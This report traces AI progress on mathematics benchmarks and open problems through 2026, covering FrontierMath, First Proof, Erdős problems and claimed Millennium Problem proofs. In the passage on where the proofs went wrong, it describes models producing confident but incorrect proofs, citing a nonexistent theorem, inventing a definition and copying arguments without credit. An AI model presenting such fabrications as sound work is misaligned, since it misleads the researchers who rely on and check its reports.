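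The problems in each paper were meant to get harder, but the models did significantly better at the fourth level than the third. Human difficulty was still a rough guide, since the last two levels were the hardest for the models too.

### FrontierMath and its answer key

The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), noted that olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt wrote that it was "obviously not" clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was on the horizon. He listed obstacles such as long context, consistency and unclear rewards, but said researchers might soon overcome them.

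FrontierMath was designed to test harder mathematics without having people read proofs. The research organisation Epoch AI launched it in November 2024 with several hundred unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Specialists would need hours for a typical problem and days for the hardest. The models could write and run code, and a program checked their final answers. The mathematicians wrote the problems so that the correct answers were almost impossible to guess at random.

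In one published example, the solver has to find a polynomial of degree 19 that meets several conditions, then calculate its value at 19. The answer has 25 digits, so nobody will guess it at random. But the polynomial belongs to the well-known family of Chebyshev polynomials, and a solver who suspects this can get the correct answer without proving that the polynomial meets the most difficult condition.

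When FrontierMath launched, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. Tao, who had seen some of the hardest, expected that AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. But when Epoch later divided the problems into three tiers, about a quarter were in Tier 1, which is at the level of undergraduate work or contests. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher FrontierMath scores than people who expected it later.

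On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see many of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from telling them earlier, and admitted it should have insisted on more openness. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back as an independent check.

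In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model was different from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used much more computation than Epoch, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. But the secrecy made the 25% harder for outsiders to interpret, since they had to rely on a verbal promise.

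In July 2025, the month of the olympiad, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that could each take a specialist weeks. The best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model later solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

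The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some errors would have made the program reject correct answers. If 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, the best possible score would have been 58%, and a model that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the sound problems. So the errors explain very little of the rise.

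OpenAI had paid for Tier 4 as well, and had access to more than half of the original problems and their solutions. But prior access can't explain most of Astra's score if the corrected edition kept the problems that Epoch had withheld. A score of 97.6% means 42 problems out of 43, so the model must have missed at most one of the withheld problems.

Even a perfect score on Tier 4 would not show that a machine can discover something nobody knows. The grading program compares the model's answer with a known one, so someone must already have solved each problem. The setters also had to choose questions with a definite answer that a program can check, which excludes much of what mathematicians do.

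People disagree about how much easier it is to work on a problem that somebody has already solved. In the comments on the $500 bet, a former member of South Korea's olympiad team pointed out that contestants know the statement they have to prove is true, whereas a researcher may be trying to prove something false. Another commenter replied that this makes research only about twice as hard for a machine, which can look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. That is a good answer when one of the two is within reach, but for an open problem both may be far beyond known methods, and no problem setter has checked that either can be found. Epoch later published a separate collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

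## January to August 2026: from contest problems to research problems

After AI systems reached olympiad gold in 2025, several groups tested in 2026 whether AI could also produce the proofs that research mathematicians need. The first tests used problems whose setters had kept the solutions private, and later tests used unsolved problems.

### Ten problems in a week

On 5 February 2026 the eleven mathematicians behind First Proof posted their ten research-level problems, along with encrypted solutions that fixed the answers in advance without letting anyone read them. People had about a week to try the problems with any AI system. Lauren Williams, who set one of the problems, said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that she and a co-author had taken longer than that to solve hers, so people were unlikely to succeed in time without AI.

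The setters had tried the problems on publicly available models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced a confident-sounding proof of every problem, but only the ninth and tenth proofs were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A sketch of a proof of the first was also online, on an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website where he had overlooked it, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps. The tenth was therefore the only problem that a public model solved without a known proof to work from.

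OpenAI did better with an unreleased model that it was still training. It first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right, but withdrew its claim for one after reading the official solution, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) claims at least five. The First Proof rules barred human mathematical help, but OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. They also asked for fuller explanations after hearing from experts, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The strategy hints are the most serious of these interventions, because knowing which idea to pursue can be most of the work of finding a proof. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

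Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a system built on its Gemini model that writes a proof, checks it and revises it. Aletheia released answers to six of the ten problems. *RMA* (2026) reports that experts unanimously accepted five and reached no clear verdict on the other, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts all six because most assessors accepted each one. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Williams later estimated that AI systems had together solved six to eight of the ten, but nobody had formally graded the answers.

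Formal grading would have helped check claims like those in *Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?* by Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026). Their program, built on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, reported correct solutions to all ten problems, and they said they had fully verified the fourth. That problem asks whether an inequality holds for a quantity calculated from the roots of a polynomial. In the program's answer, the inequality fails in the trivial case of a polynomial with one root, and the quantity is zero for every polynomial of higher degree with distinct roots. A specialist would be unlikely to ask about such a quantity, so the program or its users probably misread the formula.

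The same program had solved all twelve problems in two sets at the level of a Chinese contest for university students, by the team's own marking, but it solved none of the famous conjectures in another set. So public models of that generation could solve practically every problem in a hard student contest, while the First Proof setters got only two correct proofs out of ten from similar models. OpenAI's results fell less, from 83% of the marks at the 2025 olympiad to at least half of the First Proof problems, but the First Proof result came from a newer model with some human help.

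### Thirty referees

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a much stricter test. They collected ten new problems from other mathematicians, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before choosing the final ten, they tried the candidates on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten. At the end of May they ran four systems themselves, giving each 24 hours to work on the ten problems without human help.

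Thirty specialists then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Two or three read each proof. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix any errors and would not need to check the fixes.

Every system had to use publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia and unreleased OpenAI models. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The three university teams entered harnesses, programs that call a chatbot many times, for example to check an answer and try again.

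| System | Problems passed | Cost of the run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Technical faults lowered two of the scores. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed. The Princeton team reported that timeouts corrupted parts of its run. Some other verdicts were close, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a score of four to five and ProofCouncil six to seven.

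At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this does not mean that any single system scored 70%. A mathematician who wanted a passing proof for each of the seven would have to find them among 39 submissions. It took 30 specialists to determine that 17 of those submissions passed.

The harnesses did better than the chatbot alone but cost much more. ProofCouncil mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and could also consult Claude and Gemini. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the system passed six of the nine problems that both systems answered, at about $350 a problem, while the chatbot alone passed four, at about $12 a problem. ProofCouncil's most expensive answer, to Problem 4, cost $951, and the referees rejected it.

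No system solved Problems 4, 8 or 10, and the time people had spent on a problem did not predict whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy took four to five months of serious effort to prove Problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote an essentially flawless proof of it for $11. Larry Guth proved Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, in roughly two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it, but none of the four systems made substantial progress on that problem.

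Distance from published work seems to have mattered more. Williams said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the literature in subject or method. Problem 2 was close to published work. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a smooth paper strip one unit wide must be more than √3 units long to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he asked about surfaces made of flat triangles that stretch in some directions, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his proof to the new setting.

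Not all the successes were translations. The question in Problem 5 is whether a system can have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour if its equation includes a random term and a sudden push whenever the solution crosses zero. Three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs by a different route, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

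An answer could pass without solving the whole problem. Problem 3 involves coins that each come up heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The question is for which p the total weight of the heads reaches p with probability at least p. The setters could prove that this holds only for certain values, including every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions, and showed that it fails for nearly every p above 1/3. Most of the range below 1/3 remains open, and settling it may be about as hard as proving an almost 40-year-old conjecture.

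### Where the proofs went wrong

The referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but gave little detail for the difficult one. Petrov and colleagues had seen much the same in olympiad proofs a year earlier. The gap is harder to notice in research, because a proof may properly cite a published theorem instead of proving it. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper by Guth it named as the source. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and the model deduced the result from it in a few lines. On Problem 10, Momus made up a definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

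Other failures did less harm because the system reported them. ProofCouncil made some progress on Problem 4, and its answer stated clearly that it had not proved the result. Readers can use a partial proof that is labeled as one, whereas a specialist may need hours to detect a false citation, and other readers may miss it. ChatGPT's proof for Problem 5 relied on a theorem that holds almost everywhere, but wrongly stated that it holds everywhere. One referee commented that a non-specialist would struggle to find this error.

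The systems also failed to credit work they had evidently used. Two of the solutions to Problem 2 copied Schwartz's arguments, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing his paper. A third cited it only as background to a different part. Abouzaid and colleagues said they would have flagged this as plagiarism if a person had submitted it, but they didn't fail correct proofs for it.

In August Tao cited First Proof as an independent assessment of AI on new mathematics, although he was one of the leaders of the UCLA team. A third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to twelve pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems and a new run of ProofCouncil passed nine, while three other systems passed four, three and none. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the system that passed three had declined to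 answer five. The problems and the marking had changed, so the rise from six to nine isn't a precise measure of progress, but it is hard to explain without some real improvement.

### When "open" meant that nobody had found the paper

First Proof problems all have solutions. For open problems, the easiest place to look was a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems in his papers and letters, and Bloom's site lists them and marks each as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems on the site were open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" meant, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

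That October, Sawhney thought Problem 339 looked too easy to have stayed open so long. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that already contained the answer. He and Sellke, who had recently gone to work at OpenAI, found published solutions to nine more problems the same way. The searches were useful, and the ten problems could be marked as solved, but the model had not solved any of them itself.

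Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas morning that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333 by itself, the first case of its kind as far as they knew. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In early January Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. They had learned to present problems to the model as easier than they were, because it made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved.

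These stories leave out how often the method fails. Feng (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, and 23 co-authors supplied a denominator by running a Gemini system on 700 of the problems marked open. The work went in stages:

1. The system attempted all 700 problems.
2. An AI check of the written arguments discarded most of the unpromising answers.
3. Mathematicians read those that remained. Many were technically correct but worthless, because the system had taken advantage of an ambiguity or misprint in the problem and proved something trivial.
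4. The team searched the literature for earlier solutions, which proved harder than checking the proofs.

The system gave correct and meaningful answers to thirteen problems. Nine were already in the literature, and the other four, 0.6% of the problems attempted, appeared to be new. The team warned against excitement even about these four, since the right expert could probably have solved most of the problems the system settled.

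A second DeepMind team reported in May that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The proofs were reliable because the system worked in Lean, but this count was also too high. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, including parts and variants of problems, and that the nine successes concerned seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously settled four.

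Even an accurate count of the problems AI solved is little guide to their importance. Bloom points out that many of them were obscure until his website made them popular, and that their solutions slightly modified well-known techniques.

### Open problems that a program can mark

Epoch AI tried to judge the importance of problems before they were solved. Early in 2026 it released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The contributors rated how significant a solution would be, from moderately interesting to a breakthrough, and estimated how long the best-placed mathematician would need to find one. The time estimates ranged from a week to ten years, though the contributors warned that they might be no better than noise.

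A program has to check solutions that nobody has seen before, so the collection includes only problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to test. One asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have an intricate pattern of symmetries called M₂₃. Known search methods can't feasibly find one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate. Another asks for a method to decide whether a given knot can be untied by letting the string pass through itself just once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that the alternative of having people read written proofs was too slow and error-prone to repeat for every model.

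This rule excludes most of mathematics. A typical open problem requires a proof that something holds in all cases, and no single object can settle it. Epoch acknowledged that its problems tend to be concrete and may not require building a theory. Some of its problems may have no solution, so a failure doesn't show that the model was weak. In July Epoch removed two problems because their marking programs might have missed correct answers.

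Epoch also left out searches for counterexamples to conjectures that most mathematicians believe, because a true conjecture has no counterexample. This was a sensible way to avoid impossible questions, but the most important AI result of the spring was a counterexample of this kind.

### Points one unit apart

You can easily try the unit-distance problem on paper by drawing some dots and counting the pairs that are exactly one centimetre apart. A row of dots spaced a centimetre apart has one fewer such pair than it has dots. A large square grid with the same spacing has about two pairs per dot, because most dots have four neighbours at that distance and each pair contains two dots.

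A finer grid gives more pairs. If the dots are a fifth of a centimetre apart, the dot five steps to the right is one centimetre away, and so is the dot three steps right and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². In all directions, each dot away from the edge has 12 neighbours at exactly one centimetre, which makes about six pairs per dot.

With more dots, one can choose finer grids that have more of these coincidences, so the number of pairs per dot keeps growing, but very slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He proposed that n dots have at most n^(1+o(1)) such pairs, which means that for any fixed exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof and later raised the prize to $500.

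OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed power above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many dots in which the number of pairs at distance one exceeds the number of dots raised to that power. The grid has many pairs of dots the same distance apart because its dots correspond to whole numbers, which satisfy equations like 3² + 4² = 5². Roughly speaking, the model replaced the whole numbers with their counterparts in much larger number systems, called number fields, where there are many more ways to make a length of one. The proof requires infinitely many of these systems, with enough such lengths but without the dots becoming too spread out. An argument that goes back to Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich shows that they exist.

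The nine outside mathematicians who checked the proof published comments on it and a shorter version of the argument. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, who joined OpenAI in July, called it "definitely an intimidating construction". Their check is good evidence that the proof is right, but it doesn't show how the model found it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Johnson that the company had not tuned the model for mathematics and that the model had worked without human input.

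Other mathematicians strengthened the unit-distance result within weeks and used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture. It says that if you add and multiply the numbers in a set in pairs, either the different sums or the different products must be nearly as numerous as possible. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, give only 19 sums but many more products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on give few products but many sums. Bloom and three colleagues disproved the conjecture for real numbers by finding sets with too few of both, but it is still open for whole numbers. Researchers have also used the unit-distance result to study how fast a computer can find the two points in a set that are furthest apart.

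This result met the threshold of proving something that specialists had tried and failed to prove. Three weeks later, the public ChatGPT gave passing proofs for only half of the lemmas in First Proof's second batch. The two models were different, which explains some of the contrast, but OpenAI also needed only one success on a question it chose, while First Proof counted successes on ten problems that other people had chosen.

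### Ten results and an unknown number of failures

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to a second famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with finding it. The conjecture is about formulas that use only addition and multiplication to move every point of space to a new position. At each point, the Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or squash the space nearby. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and never zero, other formulas of the same kind can always undo the move.

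Such a counterexample is short enough for anyone with an algebra system to check, by calculating the determinant and showing that two different points map to the same point. Specialists mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open, so the result is less important than the conjecture's fame suggests.

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from several fields, produced by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that there had been no progress on the main questions for at least ten years. One result is about colouring the lines between every pair of dots without making a triangle of a single colour. With two colours this is possible for at most five dots, and with three for at most 16. The model proved that the largest possible number of dots grows faster than any exponential as the number of colours increases.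 Other results included tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite rearrangements cannot approximate.

People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each result. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi noted that the files did not establish whether each formal statement matched the claim in the paper, though early checks looked good. OpenAI also published an account of the model's thinking on each problem, but not the prompts.

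OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its existing model's prices. The wording suggests a total for all ten, or $200 each, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, read it as the cost of each solution. He also noted a larger omission, that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.

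OpenAI described the ten as a selection, and any failed attempts would raise the average cost per solution. If each attempt cost $200 and one in a hundred succeeded, each solution would cost $20,000.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Epoch and Bloom measured models' success rate on open Erdős problems that month. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. The models had to prove or disprove a Lean version of each conjecture, so the test could include general statements that FrontierMath: Open Problems leaves out. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

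A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but the expected cost per solution, including failed attempts, is about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom thought even this might be a modest price for solving an important open problem.

Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. These cost over $220,000 and raised the number of problems solved at least once to five. One of the newly solved problems was Problem 1 on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved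 this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

The repeated attempts also showed how much Astra's results depended on luck. It solved the two problems from the main test every time (six out of six and four out of four), but it solved two others only once in three tries. On 56 of the problems it never solved, it failed in all 172 completed attempts, so trying again a few times didn't help for most of the list.

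The 3% may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model could find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean. The prose proof of the unit-distance result is 18 pages long, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the prose version could cite.

The choice of problems also lowers the score. Bloom could select only problems still open in August, which excluded the unit-distance conjecture and the Erdős problems among OpenAI's ten results. He estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Including them would raise the share solved to between 7% and 10%, though companies had solved them under conditions outsiders could not check.

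In August, a leading model could settle a few of the hardest Erdős problems but failed at the great majority. That rate was soon outdated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

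## September to December 2026: open problems solved in bulk

In August 2026 the best available models still failed at nearly all of the hardest Erdős problems. By late November, AI systems had produced Lean proofs of two Millennium Prize Problems and part of a third. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. In the 26 years since, people had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

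### Breaking the equations of fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

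The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and a proof of any of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B state that the flow always stays smooth when no external force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D state that the flow can stop being smooth, and they allow a smooth external force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

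It is easy to choose a motion u whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force f that would produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. In OpenAI's solution, a whirlpool spirals inwards, getting thinner, longer and faster. The terms on the left of the equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid's speed can become infinite when no force acts on it.

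According to OpenAI, the work began on 1 September, when its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other questions. The system consisted of many agents, divided into groups. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and send messages to others in its group. Different groups received different versions of each problem.

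One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that these can break down with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium Problems and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share the best ideas from each group with other groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof.

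Quanta Magazine calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents found the proof, while people decided which problem got the computing power and which partial results to share. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for the roughly 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes. The internal model's real cost may be quite different.

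### A rumour and a complaint

Mathematicians had also done groundwork for the result. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had seen that it might be possible to make the equations break down using only the outside force, which others had often overlooked. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement. With help from Anthropic's models, they proved on 15 August that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force. They released their work only hours before the announcement.

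According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after word of his research spread, and of copying the pair's approach. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It also pointed out that the proofs differ and that its Euler result needs no outside force. The official problem mentions such a force, so OpenAI's attempt at a forced version is weak evidence of copying. But no one can tell from the public evidence what the model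 had learned from its training data.

The rumour probably helped even if nothing else leaked. Someone working on an open problem usually doesn't know whether a solution is within reach, but OpenAI's staff believed that somebody had just found one. They were mistaken, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only the forced Euler problem. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), worried that a rumour could now trigger a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project had time to develop. Mathematicians might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' products for unpublished work.

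### Two proofs of one theorem

The written proof is 166 pages long. Soon after its release, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). Confidence in the result therefore depended on Lean.

A month later Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean code does not follow the paper. Besides the extra derivative in one lemma, they found a larger difference in how the two limit the size of a term involving the pressure. The paper uses a single quantity, while the closest Lean theorem uses a second quantity as well and rests on a substantively different argument. The paper's limit can't be derived from the Lean one.

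Bastounis and colleagues also argue that this kind of mismatch is hard to prevent in general. They report that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. So no method can guarantee a faithful translation of every text, but people or machines could still translate a particular paper well.

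According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the team doesn't dispute the theorem itself, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the case for the theorem would be stronger, but readers would have been wrong to think that the Lean proof supported the written one. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### Three hundred and seventy-two out of 4,000

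On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the same internal model. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the model solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave it, which would be a success rate of 9.3%.

Some of the claims concern famous questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. It also lists an answer to the free group factor problem, a question about infinite-dimensional algebra from the 1940s.

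The figure of 372 counts families of related results, not exactly solved problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can hold a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the release includes significant progress on problems as well as solutions. OpenAI published only what it judged significant enough, so the 9% is roughly the share of problems that led to something it wanted to publish.

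The total of 372 is still weak evidence of the model's ability, because OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve. If 400 of the 4,000 problems were obscure questions that few people had tried, and the model solved 320 of them, then it solved only 52 of the other 3,600, or 1.4%. Another model might solve 9.3% of easy and hard problems alike. Both would solve 372 in total, but the second would be much more useful to a mathematician with a hard problem.

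A list of failures would also show how often the model presented a wrong proof as correct. In First Proof's February test, for example, only two of the public models' ten proofs were right. Someone who uses such a model needs to know what share of its apparent proofs are correct, and a count of published successes doesn't provide this. Epoch AI counted every failure when it reported Astra's 3% on its list of hard Erdős problems, so that result looks poor beside a count of successes alone.

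Readers soon found mistakes. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen. Together these 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 in the collection. The real share with errors may well be higher, since specialists are unlikely to have read most of the collection in a few days.

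Lean code accompanied 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third. The Indian Express later reported Lean code for 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%. Because one figure counts problems and the other counts manuscripts, the difference doesn't measure how much Lean code OpenAI added. On either count, most of the results had no formal check, and OpenAI warned that some of those might contain errors.

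The method was very different from the one used for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If so, the computation needed for a publishable result had fallen enormously within weeks, although most of the problems were easier. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, said people should treat this as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

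The prompts would help settle the matter, because a prompt can hint at which idea to try. An independent group of nine mathematicians, formed after the Navier–Stokes announcement to advise AI companies, had asked for prompts and computing costs, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, but not the prompts or the cost of each problem.

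### Needles, logic puzzles and quarks

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One was a proof in all dimensions of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves behave. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that, according to the company, the result also proves the Kakeya conjecture.

A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one pointing in every direction. Mathematicians discovered a century ago that such a set can have zero area in the plane, or zero volume in space. The conjecture is that the set must still have full dimension, so in three-dimensional space it can't be as thin as a surface. Mathematicians had proved this only up to three dimensions. Hong Wang, who proved the three-dimensional case with Joshua Zahl, won a Fields Medal in July 2026. OpenAI released the model's proof immediately, for mathematicians to check and explain.

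The second result contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most computer scientists believed. The hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT, in which there are n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any combination of true and false statements satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero.

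OpenAI's model described an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that for every δ, however small. For example, an algorithm that needed 2^√n steps would take about a thousand steps for 100 statements, while trying every choice would take about 10³⁰. But 2^√n still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so disproving the hypothesis doesn't make such problems easy or settle P versus NP, another of the Millennium Problems.

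Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis. Many of them show that some task has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, those results would no longer be a reason to think a fast algorithm is impossible. OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper and asked a group that includes Impagliazzo and Paturi to check and explain the work.

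The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory. The Millennium Problem requires a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, without simplifying approximations, and that it predicts no massless particles (the mass gap). OpenAI claimed only to have proved existence, so the prize problem is still open.

At first OpenAI kept the whole proof secret while five physicists examined it. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint reported that they still hadn't released the written proof or given a reason. The mathematicians' advisory group had warned companies not to give selected people first access, as OpenAI did. The group feared that companies would choose people unfairly and use their reputations to gain credibility.

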